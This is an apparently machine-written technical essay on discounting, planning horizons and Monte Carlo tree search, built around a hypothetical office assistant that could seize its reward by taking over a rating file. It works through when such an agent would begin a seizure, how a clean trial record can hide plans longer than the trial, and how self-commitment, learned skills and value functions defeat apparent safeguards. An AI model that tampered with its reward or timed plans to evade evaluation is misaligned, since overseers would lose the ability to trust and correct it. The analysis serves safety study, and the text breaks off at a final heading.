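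For about 100 steps the agent took only the small reward. It then began to collect the large reward of 1,000 occasionally, returning to the small one for a few steps in between. These intervals shrank until it pursued the large reward without interruption. Its total of 15,412 corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. Lamont and colleagues present this as a demonstration of a growing planning horizon, which was at first too short for the agent to pursue the large reward.

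The formula does not support this reading of the first 100 steps. At step 1, the reward of 1,000 is worth about 164 to the agent, while seven small rewards in a row are worth about 10, so an exact planner would start along the chain at once. Even with an exponent of 3, it would take the reward of 4 only once before starting. Hutter gives the number of steps that hold half the remaining discount weight for this family of discounts. For an exponent of 1.01, that number is about 2¹⁰⁰ times the agent's age, so the agent is not short-sighted at step 1.

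Weak search is a better explanation. With an exploration constant of 0.001, the search tends to stay with whatever looked good in its first few rollouts, and a random sequence that begins along the chain has only a 1 in 32 chance of completing it. The growing horizon probably helped later. The agent values the large reward about 16 times as highly as seven small ones at step 1 and about 35 times as highly at step 100, so even a poor search became more likely to find it.

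So for 100 steps, a very patient agent behaved exactly like an impatient one. The test proposed earlier for the office assistant would have shown the difference at step 1, because the agent would have preferred the complete six-move sequence to taking the reward of 4.

### When an agent keeps to its plans

An agent is time-consistent if it acts in each situation as it earlier planned to. People often don't. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow.

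To cover every kind of discounting, the two authors give the agent a separate list of weights at each age, with one weight for each future date. They prove that the agent is consistent in all environments exactly when every later list is a constant multiple of the first, ignoring dates that have already passed. A choice between rewards on two dates depends only on the ratio of the two dates' weights. If that ratio changes as the dates come closer, there is some pair of rewards for which the agent changes its mind.

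With a constant γ, a reward always has γ times the weight of the same reward one step earlier. With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1, a reward 11 steps away has 92% of the weight of one 10 steps away, but a reward one step away has 50% of the weight of an immediate one. Power discounting and a fixed final date pass the test because their weights are attached to dates and do not change as the agent ages. A moving window fails. If the weights depend only on the delay, a constant γ is the only consistent choice. The economist Robert Strotz published this result in 1955, and it follows from the theorem in a few lines.

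The theorem guarantees only that some environment will reveal an agent's inconsistency, and many may not. This explains a result that surprised Lamont and colleagues. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one the agent had planned one step earlier. The hyperbolic agent acted inconsistently at all 200 steps for κ = 1.8 and at none for any other κ. Likewise, Lattimore and Hutter note that chess programs search to a fixed depth, which is a moving window, and that this seldom hurts their play, presumably because few games reward a player for repeatedly postponing the same gain.

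They also prove that an agent loses little reward if its discounting is only slightly inconsistent. The reward it loses by changing its mind, judged by its first list of weights, is at most the sum of the differences between the lists it uses at successive ages, plus an arbitrarily small term. Rounding errors in γ and cutting off a consistent discount at a great depth therefore do little harm.

Hyperbolic discounting can also be used beyond planners in small test environments. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* proposes a deep reinforcement learning agent that uses hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounting to choose actions, while still learning with standard methods.

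### A seizure the assistant always puts off

Suppose the office assistant discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1. As before, honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and a seizure has an expected reward of 0.9 per step. Here, the seizure takes ten steps of preparation without reward.

The assistant has to decide how many steps, s, to work before it starts. With each extra step of work, it gains 0.5 at a distance of s steps and loses an expected 0.9 at a distance of s + 10. Postponing is better as long as 0.5/(1+s) exceeds 0.9/(11+s), which holds for s below 11.5, so the best plan is to answer letters for 12 steps and then begin. The same calculation on the next step again puts the start 12 steps away, so the assistant never seizes the channel, although it always plans to.

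Even with only one step of preparation left, the assistant would rather answer a letter first, because the 0.9 it would get on the next step counts for half, or 0.45, and the letter gives it 0.5 now. Only a less impatient assistant starts preparing at once. At κ = 0.1 it does so if the preparation takes at most 8 steps, and at κ = 0.01 if it takes at most 80.

A deadline ends this restraint. Suppose the administrator's account is the only way in and will close in five steps, and an interrupted attempt cannot resume. At the last chance, the assistant has to choose between starting its plan to seize the reward and working forever. The weights 1/(1+d) fall so slowly that the distant future outweighs any finite period of preparation, so the assistant starts the plan, however long it is.

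The postponement also ends if the agent knows that its later preferences will differ. Lattimore and Hutter propose that such an agent treat its later selves as other players in a game, each of whom controls one step. They show that this game always has a solution in which no self has reason to depart from its part. In the assistant's case, if preparation always runs to its end once begun, each self prefers to wait if the next self that will start is at most 385 steps away, and otherwise prefers to start now. The starting dates in a solution are therefore 386 steps apart, and some self seizes the reward within that time.

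There are 386 such schedules, which differ in when the first start happens. The paper describes this kind of ambiguity as a weakness of the approach and another reason to use consistent discounts. In its example, the first self moves first and can pick the solution that suits it best. The assistant's first self would pick the schedule that starts after 12 steps, the same plan it could not carry out before it understood its own habits.

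The assistant might also commit itself in advance. Lattimore and Hutter observe that an agent which expects to become short-sighted may gain by giving up something to do so. Writing a script that will start the preparation in 12 steps, without asking again, might take one step. The assistant would then have no later decision to postpone.

These escapes require the assistant to notice a deadline, predict its own behaviour or automate a task, and a more capable assistant will be better at all three. Hyperbolic discounting is therefore a poor safeguard, even though it can make a naive agent put off seizing reward indefinitely.

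### Horizons that grow with age

A consistent agent with a growing horizon may begin with nearly the same plan as the procrastinating assistant, but it acts on that plan. With power discounting at an exponent of 1.01 and the same ten-step seizure, the assistant plans at step 1 to work until step 13 and then begin. Its discount weights are assigned to fixed dates, so the plan does not change, and the assistant begins the seizure at step 13.

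The assistant starts longer plans proportionally later. At step t, starting a plan of k steps immediately beats postponing it when 0.9 times the weight of step t + k exceeds 0.5 times the weight of step t, which happens once t is greater than about 1.27k. If a plan needs 1,000 steps of preparation, the assistant answers letters for about 1,270 steps and then starts to take over the file, even though its design hasn't changed and it has received no new information.

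The company can therefore learn little about longer plans from a clean trial record. A trial of n steps can expose only seizures that take up to about 0.79n steps to prepare. A plan that needs more time does not begin during the trial, although the assistant has already scheduled it. If the opportunity would otherwise disappear, the schedule gives no protection, since an assistant with this exponent would start the 1,000-step plan at step 1.

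Researchers in the theory of universal agents have argued for growing horizons because every alternative requires someone to pick a time scale. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) goes through the options for AIXI. If the agent's lifetime is known, the agent can add up all rewards until the end, but usually nobody knows it in advance, because people decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs. A constant γ can represent a fixed chance of surviving each step, but it still introduces a time scale of 1/(1−γ).

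Removing the limit leads to a different failure. The paper describes an agent that may take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is 10 days of work followed by 100 days of holiday. As the lifetime grows, the best plan starts with more work, and an agent with an infinite lifetime works for ever. An undiscounted assistant could put off seizing reward for ever in the same way, as one with a moving window can.

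A horizon that grows in proportion to age avoids both problems. The paper compares it to human planning, since people seldom plan much further ahead than they have already lived. For theoretical purposes, its author prefers a discount under which the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. He leaves open whether this choice matters much or whether any very large horizon would work as well.

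Three years later, Hutter recommended a weight of 1/k² for the reward at step k. With the nearly identical weight 1/(k(k+1)), the assistant waits longer than before and begins the 1,000-step seizure at about step 2,930. If it had only one chance to start, it would accept at any step from 1,250 onwards. Hutter also points out that raising a constant γ during an agent's life makes its plans inconsistent. If the company moves its assistant from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99, the assistant will accept 20-step plans that it previously rejected. An assistant that foresaw the change would disapprove of it, because those plans aren't worth the time under its current weights.

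A long horizon discourages careless tampering. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. With no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly, but the paper predicts that it would resist because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long run, much as most people avoid hard drugs.

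The argument holds for hacks that shorten the agent's life. Suppose the assistant can edit the file in a single step, receive five perfect ratings and then be switched off. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), it accepts during its first four steps, when the next few ratings make up most of what it values. It is indifferent at step 5 and refuses from step 6. A slow seizure that also protects it from being switched off becomes attractive only much later. Until then the assistant does honest work, and this period lasts longer if the shortest secure plan takes more steps. The comparison with drugs doesn't apply to the slow plan, because success lengthens the agent's life.

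## Tree search without guidance: how much compute a long plan needs

In the 2017 delayed-reward experiment, the agent had 128 possible plans and still overlooked the best one for about 100 steps. The office assistant would have vastly more possible plans, including the one to take over the rating file. How many of them a planner must examine depends on its search method and on how exactly the assistant has to follow the takeover plan for it to work.

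### Examining every future

The most thorough planner considers every action it could take, every way the world could respond, every action after that, and so on to a chosen depth. It then works backwards from the end, assuming that it takes the best available action at each point. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2009) gives the time this takes as O(|A × X|ᵐ), where |A × X| is the number of action-response pairs and m is the depth. One of the paper's test problems is noughts and crosses, with 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations of the board. At a depth of nine steps, the formula gives about 10⁴⁷ futures, without counting the different rewards.

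Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to avoid part of this cost. For each action, their planner draws C random responses from a simulator, repeats this from each resulting state, and continues to depth H. With K actions and rewards no larger than 1, it needs time O((KC)ᴴ) to choose one action, where

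H = ⌈log_γ(λ/V)⌉,

C = (V²/λ²) · (2H log(KHV²/λ²) + log(1/λ)),

λ = ε(1−γ)²/4 and V = 1/(1−γ).

Here ε is the amount by which the agent's discounted return may fall short of the best possible. The formula does not include the number of states in the world, so a large and complicated office does not by itself make planning harder, but a long horizon does. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a depth of 101 steps and about 10¹³⁶⁸ units of computation. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, called the work needed in practice "overwhelmingly large".

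Better algorithms can lower this figure, but Kearns and colleagues proved that none can avoid exponential growth on every problem. Their proof uses a tree with two actions at each step and a reward at one randomly chosen end point, with none elsewhere. A planner that learns about the tree only by simulating it, and must come within ε of the best return from every state, needs at least 2ᴴ simulator calls, up to a constant factor, where H is now log(1/ε)/log(1/γ). For ε = 0.1, 2ᴴ is about 4 million at γ = 0.9 and about 10⁶⁹ at γ = 0.99.

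A reward-seizure plan that yields no reward until its last step resembles this tree. Raising γ makes the assistant willing to prepare for longer, but it also makes the longest acceptable plans harder to find. In the earlier example, the assistant would accept up to 5 steps of preparation without reward at γ = 0.9, and up to 58 at γ = 0.99. With four actions available at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of 5 steps and about 8 × 10³⁴ of 58 steps.

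### How Monte Carlo tree search spends its rollouts

Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted a planner that gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it and finds the best action if it runs for long enough. Their algorithm, UCT, builds a tree of possible futures one rollout at a time. Veness and colleagues adapted it to agents that don't know the rules of their environment and called the result ρUCT. Each rollout has four phases:

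1. Selection: the planner starts from the present and moves through the part of the tree it has already built, choosing an action at each point.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point.
3. Simulation: it continues from there with some simple rule, usually random actions, until it has simulated m steps in total.
4. Backup: it adds up the rewards along the way and updates the average for every point it passed through.

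In the selection phase, the planner picks the action with the highest score v + c√(ln N / n). Here v is the action's average return so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the second term is an exploration bonus. N is the number of rollouts that have passed through the current point, n is the number of those that took this action, and c is the exploration constant. After 500 rollouts, an action tried 5 times has a bonus of 1.11c, while one tried 400 times has a bonus of 0.12c. The planner therefore retries an action that looks worse once its larger bonus outweighs its lower average.

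The planner searches only to its horizon of m steps, so its averages leave out any reward that a seizure would bring after that. More rollouts do not help, because even unlimited rollouts only complete the tree to depth m. In principle, AIXI can plan to the end of its life. Veness and colleagues found this infeasible, so they used the largest fixed horizon they could. While learning, their agent ran 500 rollouts per decision, with horizons of 2 steps for a simplified poker, 4 for a version of Pac-Man and 12 for a small grid.

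In one of their test problems, the agent sits on a chair facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening lowers its reward by 1 and correctly indicates which door hides the gold 85% of the time, but it works only while the agent is seated, and the agent must stand before it can open a door. Listening, standing and opening take three steps, so a planner with a horizon of m = 2 counts the lost reward but not the benefit. Veness and colleagues note that their planner recommends gathering information only if the benefit arrives within its horizon. The same applies to the experiments in Cohen's argument, through which an agent learns that its reward follows the number in the file.

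A developer can let the search depth grow with computing time instead of fixing it by hand. Kocsis and Szepesvári describe searching in phases, each deeper than the last. In their experiments, they approximated this by making rollouts less likely to stop at points that earlier rollouts had visited often. This removes the hard cut-off, but the search still needs enough compute to find a plan.

Their main theorem covers problems that last D steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the planner multiplies the exploration bonus by D, the error in its value estimate after n rollouts is O(log n / n), and the chance that it picks a wrong first action falls to zero at a polynomial rate. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Shah and colleagues later found the original analysis incorrect because it assumed an independence between samples that does not hold. They proved convergence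 for a different, polynomial bonus in worlds without chance events. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) provides a guarantee for worlds with chance events. It also shows how to calculate a sufficient number of rollouts from an estimate of the smallest gap in value between the best action and the alternatives.

### A chain of small rewards that defeats UCT

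A search that is guaranteed to find the best plan in the limit can still take a very long time to find it. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a problem where this happens. The agent has D steps and can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of (D−1)/D, stopping at the second gives (D−2)/D, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing through all D steps gives 1. With D = 20, the agent gets 0.95 for stopping immediately, 0.90 for stopping after continuing once, and 1 for continuing all twenty times.

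Until a rollout reaches the end of the chain, every rollout that continues earns less than one that stops at once. The average for continuing therefore stays below the average for stopping, and only the few rollouts assigned by the exploration bonus continue. The same thing happens to those few at each later step. In UCT, if m rollouts have passed through one point on the chain by the time the search first reaches the end, at least exp(m/(2D²)) have passed through the point before it.

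With D = 20, at least 32,768 rollouts must have reached the point four steps along the chain. This requires at least 6 × 10¹⁷ rollouts to have reached the third step, and more than 10 to the power 10¹⁴ to have reached the second.

Coquelin and Munos gave a lower bound of D−1 nested exponentials for UCT, and of 2^(2^(D−1)) / D^(2D(D−1)) for a variant with a larger bonus. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in the proofs for rewards between 0 and 1 and corrected them. They also extended the result to the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess programs, on the assumption that no learned policy favours either action. The corrected bounds give the least number of rollouts before the search first reaches the reward of 1:

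| Selection rule | Lower bound | At D = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| UCT | ⌊D − 3 log₂ D − 3⌋ nested exponentials, the innermost exp(2D), each later one applied to the previous result divided by 2D² | 14 nested exponentials |
| Variant with a larger bonus | 2^(2^⌊D − 2 − 4 log₂ D⌋) | 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ |
| AlphaZero's rule, with exploration constant c = 2 | 2^(2^⌊D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD)⌋) | about 10 to the power 157,826 |

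The numerical examples in the 2024 paper are higher than its formulas support. For the second rule at a depth of 25, the paper gives 2¹⁰²⁴ rollouts, but the formula guarantees only 65,536 at that depth and first reaches 2¹⁰²⁴ at a depth of 32. The number of rollouts still grows far faster than exponentially with depth.

The assistant could face a similar pattern. Suppose its episode ends in 20 steps. The longer it works on the seizure before going back to answering letters, the fewer steps it has left to earn ratings, so longer abandoned attempts score lower. UCT would steer its rollouts away from the plan for the same reason as on the chain.

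The chain itself is an easy problem, however, and the difficulty comes from the algorithm. Orseau and Munos point out that searching every sequence in a two-action tree to a depth of 25 takes only 2²⁵ steps, about 34 million. In a deterministic environment, a planner that never repeated a finished sequence would find the reward of 1 after at most D + 1 rollouts, because the chain has only that many endings. Orseau and Munos acknowledge that their bounds don't apply to such a planner.

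Coquelin and Munos also proposed safer methods. One treats every complete sequence as a separate option with its own average and bonus. With probability at least 1−β, the total reward it loses by not choosing the best sequence every time is at most 40 · (2ᴰ/Δ) · log(2ᴰ⁺¹/(Δ²β)), where Δ is the gap between the best ending and the next best. For the chain with D = 20 and β = 0.05, this bound is about 20 billion, which is large but within reach of ordinary computers. Another method enlarges UCT's exploration bonus, most of all near the start of the tree. It also avoids the disaster on the chain, but on easy problems it doesn't concentrate on the better branch as quickly as UCT does.

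We also can't infer much about typical problems from the chain. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of rollouts. It would be a mistake to rely on the chain as a barrier to reward seizure, because a developer who wanted better planning for ordinary work could remove that barrier by changing one line of the selection rule.

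### One plan among a trillion

Suppose the assistant has four possible actions at each step, and exactly one sequence of 20 actions leads to control of the file. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. If no earlier step gives evidence of the reward, a planner with 500 random rollouts has less than one chance in two billion of finding the plan. Ten times the compute extends a complete search by about 1.7 steps.

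Computers can now check a trillion sequences fairly quickly, though. A machine that checks a million per second would get through them in 13 days, and a thousand such machines would need 18 minutes. For a 40-step plan, the thousand machines would need about 38 million years. The compute that blind search needs therefore protects the file well against a plan of 40 exact steps and poorly against one of 20, and only if the assistant has to get every step right.

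### How the number of sequences shrinks

Most plans leave some room for error. Suppose the assistant must perform 20 particular actions in order, but a wrong action only wastes a step. It might open an irrelevant folder, close it again and carry on. Each random action then has one chance in four of being the next one that the plan needs, and a longer rollout gives it more attempts:

| Steps in the rollout | Chance that one random rollout completes the plan |
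|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 40 | about 1 in 1,750 |
| 100 | about 9 in 10 |

In this case, a deeper search makes a 20-step plan easier to find. The difficulty of search protects the file only if mistakes have serious consequences, such as the computer locking an account after a wrong password and alerting the staff. Such a lock would defeat random attempts in the real office, and also in simulations if the planner's model of the office includes the lock.

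Different sequences often lead to the same situation. For example, the assistant can read two documents in either order and end up with the same information. Kearns and colleagues suggest merging points at the same depth that represent the same state, so that the tree is never wider than the number of reachable states. If the next 20 steps can lead to only 10,000 distinct situations, the merged tree has at most 200,000 points. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) proves that a Monte Carlo search that merges points this way converges. ρUCT doesn't get this reduction in tree size, because it identifies each point by the whole history that led to it.

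Rewards for partial progress reduce the search far more. If every correct step earned a small reward, the planner could find the steps one at a time and would need at most 80 trials for the 20-step plan. If it received a reward only after every fifth correct step, it would need at most 4,096. The office assistant might receive such rewards during ordinary work, if an employee gives high ratings to tasks that also happen to extend the assistant's access to the building's computers.

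Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments show that tree search can need far fewer rollouts when early steps are informative. They tested UCT on randomly generated two-player games in which each move has a hidden value and the sum of the values decides the winner, so a good early move improves the result whatever follows. In games with B moves per turn and D turns, the number of rollouts UCT needed to find the correct move grew roughly as B^(D/2), the square root of the number of possible move sequences. With two moves per turn and 20 turns, B^D is about a million and B^(D/2) is about a thousand.

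A planner can also discard actions that its model of the world shows to be pointless. If it can rule out half of the actions at every step, Kocsis and Szepesvári note, it does only (1/2)ᴰ of the work. For four actions and 20 steps, this reduces 1.1 trillion sequences to about a million. What matters for depth is the number of actions per step that remain worth examining, which researchers call the effective branching factor. The same trillion-sequence budget reaches very different depths as this number falls:

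| Actions worth examining per step | Depth covered by 1.1 trillion sequences | Steps added by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 68 | 5.7 |
| 1.1 | 291 | 24 |

*EGG-SR* (2025), a paper about searching for mathematical formulas, restates a bound by Munos that combines the effective branching factor κ with the discount factor γ. Under this bound, the value a planner loses by acting on its search result after n iterations shrinks as n^(−log(1/γ)/log κ), apart from logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99, halving the bound takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much compute if κ = 2, and about 700 times as much if κ = 1.1.

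A better model of the office lowers κ for every purpose. To book meetings and answer questions, an assistant needs to know who can reset passwords, which forms they require and when the building is empty. The same knowledge rules out most of the useless branches in a search for a way to control the file.

### What extra compute has bought in recent experiments

Recent work on search budgets mostly finds small gains from extra rollouts. *Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose the order in which a language model fills in the parts of an answer. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the rollouts from 30 to 270 improved the results by less than 2%. Exploring more broadly, which requires changing only one constant, improved them by 13.6% with much less compute.

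*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) tested search with at most 576 simulated steps per real decision, and with two and four times as many. For the two families of policies the paper labels AA, search helped substantially at the smallest budget, and larger budgets brought no consistent further gain. The planner evaluated its options against forecasts of the future. Errors in those forecasts may explain the plateau, since more simulation cannot correct them.

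Both results are consistent with the calculation for the 20-step plan, in which nine times the compute lets the search go about 1.6 steps deeper. An evaluator who tests the office assistant with more compute should therefore also vary its exploration constant and its model of the office, since either change could lead it to the seizure plan even if extra rollouts did not.

Another approach is to bound the value of the futures that a search never sampled. Massas and Indelman (2026) do this in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* for planners that prepare for the worst case within a range of possible models of the world. For any fixed way of choosing actions, they add up the probability at each future step that events have left the sampled part of the tree, then multiply the total by the maximum reward. If the assistant has 20 steps left and its tree covers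 90% of the probability at each step, the unseen futures can add at most 2 to the return when ratings cannot exceed 1.

Massas and Indelman extend the method to the best possible plan under a standard simplifying assumption about the range of models. Their planner uses the resulting limits to discard actions it can prove are worse, and stops once it has proved which first action is best. In principle, an evaluator could use such a proof to show that answering letters beats every alternative in the planner's model, including those it never simulated. The proof would depend on the ceiling on rewards, and would rule out almost no alternatives if the assistant could remove that ceiling.

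### Skills that cover several steps at once

The largest reduction comes from planning in longer units. Suppose the assistant has learned four skills of five steps each, such as logging in to a machine or copying a folder, and the 20-step plan consists of four of them in the right order. There are only 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four skills, so the assistant could check them all with fewer than the 500 rollouts used in the AIXI experiments. If it can also choose any of its four single actions each time, there are still only 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences of four choices. With skills alone, ten times the compute extends the plan by about 1.7 skills, or more than eight steps.

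The reduction in search depends on having few skills. There are 1,024 possible five-step sequences, and an assistant that treated every one as a skill would again have 1.1 trillion combinations to search. The skills must also suit the plan. If one of the four parts requires a five-action sequence that the assistant has never learned, it has to search 1,024 possibilities for that part, which is still easy.

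*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that learns such skills by itself. The program extends MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and plans with Monte Carlo tree search. At each state, an extra network predicts the sequence of actions that the program would most probably take, continuing for as long as the sequence's total probability stays above one half. If the program would choose each next action with probability 0.8, the skill is three actions long, because 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The model then predicts the result of the whole sequence in a single calculation, so the search reaches further with the same number of rollouts.

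Across 26 Atari games, MuZero averaged 923% of the human score. The new program averaged 1,054% with skills of up to three actions and 1,026% with skills of up to six, so longer skills did not help further on average. Its use of skills varied from game to game.

The skills in this design are sequences that the program already tends to perform, so it cannot have a skill for seizing its reward channel unless it has already practised doing so. But a seizure plan could consist entirely of ordinary steps. An assistant that logs in to machines, searches folders and schedules scripts every day has learned each of these as a routine, and only their combination would be new. Training on longer and more varied office work would therefore give the assistant more skills it could use in a seizure, even if it was never trained on anything resembling one.

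Skills do not weaken the limit set by discounting as long as the agent still discounts every action. Huang and colleagues' program does this, multiplying whatever follows a three-action skill by γ³. At γ = 0.9, the assistant would find the plan of four skills among 256 sequences but still reject it, because the plan takes 20 steps and the assistant accepts at most 5 steps of preparation without reward. If its designers instead counted each skill as one step, the reward at the end would keep 66% of its value instead of 12%. With the same ratings per step as before, the assistant would then find the plan and carry it out.

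## Shallow search with a learned value function

Skills let the office assistant search a long plan in fewer pieces. With a learned value function, the planner can simulate only a few steps, then add the estimated value of the situation it reaches instead of simulating the rest. If the estimate is accurate enough, a five-step search can choose a plan whose reward comes after 100 steps.

### Rewards to depth d, plus the value of what follows

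AlphaZero plans with a simulator that applies the game's actual rules to work out the position after each move. A neural network estimates who will win from that position and which moves to explore further. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a learned model. MuZero turns its past observations into an internal state. For each action it considers, it predicts the reward and the next internal state, and for each state it predicts its own choice of action and the discounted reward to come. The internal state need not resemble the real situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a model can be useful without predicting what the agent will see.

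When MuZero simulates a path of d steps, it scores the path as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d + γᵈ·v(s_d),

where r₁ to r_d are the predicted rewards and v(s_d) is the value function's estimate for the state at the end. In board games there are no rewards before the end and γ is 1, so only the last term counts. In Atari games γ is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 decisions, or 22 seconds of play. MuZero runs only 50 simulations per decision there, and each adds one state to the tree, so the search cannot look more than 50 steps ahead. It usually sees much less far, because it divides the simulations between several options. Most of its foresight in Atari therefore comes from the value function.

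Suppose the assistant searches five steps ahead and is considering a plan that needs 100 steps of preparation without reward. As in the break-even example, work gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a seizure succeeds 90% of the time and then gives 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.999, five steps of work yield about 2.5 and five steps of preparation yield nothing, so a search that ignored later rewards would choose work. If the search adds accurate estimates of the value after step five, working is worth 500 and the plan is worth 814. The assistant then chooses the plan, by the same margin as if it had simulated all 100 steps.

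For the plan to win, the position five steps into it must score more than 0.5/(1−γ) divided by γ⁵. Whether an accurate value function gives it such a score depends on γ:

| γ | Value of working for ever | Score the position needs | Accurate score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.0004 | Work |
| 0.99 | 50 | 52.6 | 34.6 | Work |
| 0.999 | 500 | 502.5 | 818 | Seize |

An accurate value function removes the limit from search depth but not the limit from discounting, because it discounts the payoff over the remaining 95 steps with the same γ. A smaller error in the value function is enough to mislead a more patient agent. Suppose the plan cannot succeed, and after five steps the assistant could only go back to its letters. At γ = 0.999, it would still start the plan if the value function overrated that position by a little more than 0.5%, whereas at γ = 0.9 the error would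 have to be about 69%.

### Where a high score for a half-finished seizure could come from

AlphaZero's network learns its value estimates from finished games. The assistant has presumably never completed a plan to seize reward, so it is not obvious why its value function would rate the halfway point of such a plan highly.

The value function could have learned the score from experience of the payoff. MuZero trains its value function on the rewards of the next n steps plus its search's estimate for the state n steps later, so high values spread backwards. Suppose n is 10 and the assistant has once received a run of perfect ratings from a seized file. The last ten states before the payoff gain a high value first, then the ten before those, and a state 95 steps away gains one after about ten rounds of training. The steps can come from different occasions. The assistant might obtain the password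 one day and do nothing with it, and on another day start with the password and edit the file. Training can join the two records if they share a state. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, repeats its searches on stored records with its latest network, which lets values spread without new experience.

A value function can learn from experience to assign high value to states that lead to seizing reward only if the training data includes the final stretch of a successful seizure and a connected series of earlier states. MuZero would not filter out this data, because it learns to predict whatever reward it observed, even if that reward was tampered with. But the company can look for these records and delete them before training.

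A value function can learn to favor steps toward a seizure by generalization, without any record of one. If the assistant's ordinary tasks were rated higher whenever it had more access to the building's computers, and the network extends that pattern to positions it has never seen, it may give a high score to a position in which the assistant holds the administrator's password. The score would reflect how useful access is for answering letters. The assistant could then acquire the password with no plan to control its ratings, and from there a five-step search might find the file.

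MuZero's search is less likely to find a seizure of reward that depends on unusual actions, because it multiplies each action's exploration bonus by the probability its policy network gives that action. If the probability is 0.001, the bonus for an untried action after 50 simulations is about 0.009, while values in the tree range from 0 to 1. The search will hardly ever try the action, so the value function will rarely score the result. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on this effect to keep illegal moves out of the tree, since the network soon learns not to predict actions that never occur in training. The effect doesn't protect against a seizure made up of everyday steps.

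The assistant could also work out the payoff inside its learned model, if that model represents the reward channel as something the assistant's actions can change. AlphaZero's simulator contains only the rules of a game, so no amount of search in it can produce a plan that involves the computer it runs on. A model like MuZero's could in principle include the file, but during honest work the number in the file always matches the employee's rating, so nothing in training would push the model to represent the two separately. A model that also had to predict the contents of every folder the assistant opens would be more likely to separate them.

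The simulation must also reach the payoff, and a five-step search from the halfway point does not. Values could still spread backwards if the assistant trained on sequences generated by its model, since an imagined payoff would then affect training as a real one does. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of methods that train this way, named after an early example, Dyna. MuZero starts its searches only from situations that actually occurred, so it would have to actually come within a few steps of the payoff before its model could help.

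### How much depth matters in practice

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much MuZero depends on search by switching parts of it off. They used eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and three simulated control problems. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Use of search | Median score |
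|---|---|
| One step of lookahead for training targets, no search for choosing actions | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and also in the final test | 100% |

Search was most useful during training. A program trained with search kept about 90% of its performance when it had to act without it, because its policy network had learned much of what the search found. If a company trained the assistant with deep search and then removed the search, the assistant would therefore keep most of its foresight.

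Even in training, it made little difference in most tasks whether Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to one, two, three or five steps. Two steps gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban, although deeper trees helped overall in four of the eight tasks, including those two. Deeper trees hurt performance in the simplified Pac-Man.

Extra search after training helped little. With 625 simulations per decision, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, and replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator gained only about two points. In Go, by contrast, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero performed about as well as AlphaZero, which uses a perfect simulator, even in searches 100 times longer than those MuZero had trained on. In Atari, its gains stopped at around 100 simulations. The researchers attributed the difference to a less accurate model in Atari.

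Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every action in turn, without guidance from the policy network, and performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations let the program compare the value of each action once, yet it did much worse than when it followed its policy without searching. This is probably because the value function makes larger errors on actions the program seldom takes. An honest assistant seldom takes the steps of a seizure, so its value function's scores for a half-finished seizure are unreliable. A planner that tries everything and picks the highest score will tend to pick overrated positions.

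These results come from single tasks that are mostly predictable and fully visible to the program. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that popular test environments, even Sokoban, may not demand much planning. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later work building on MuZero has addressed learning from less data or from stored data, large sets of actions, and chance events. Handling chance events matters in an office, because the original MuZero model predicts a single outcome for each action.

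### Why a poor model favours a short horizon

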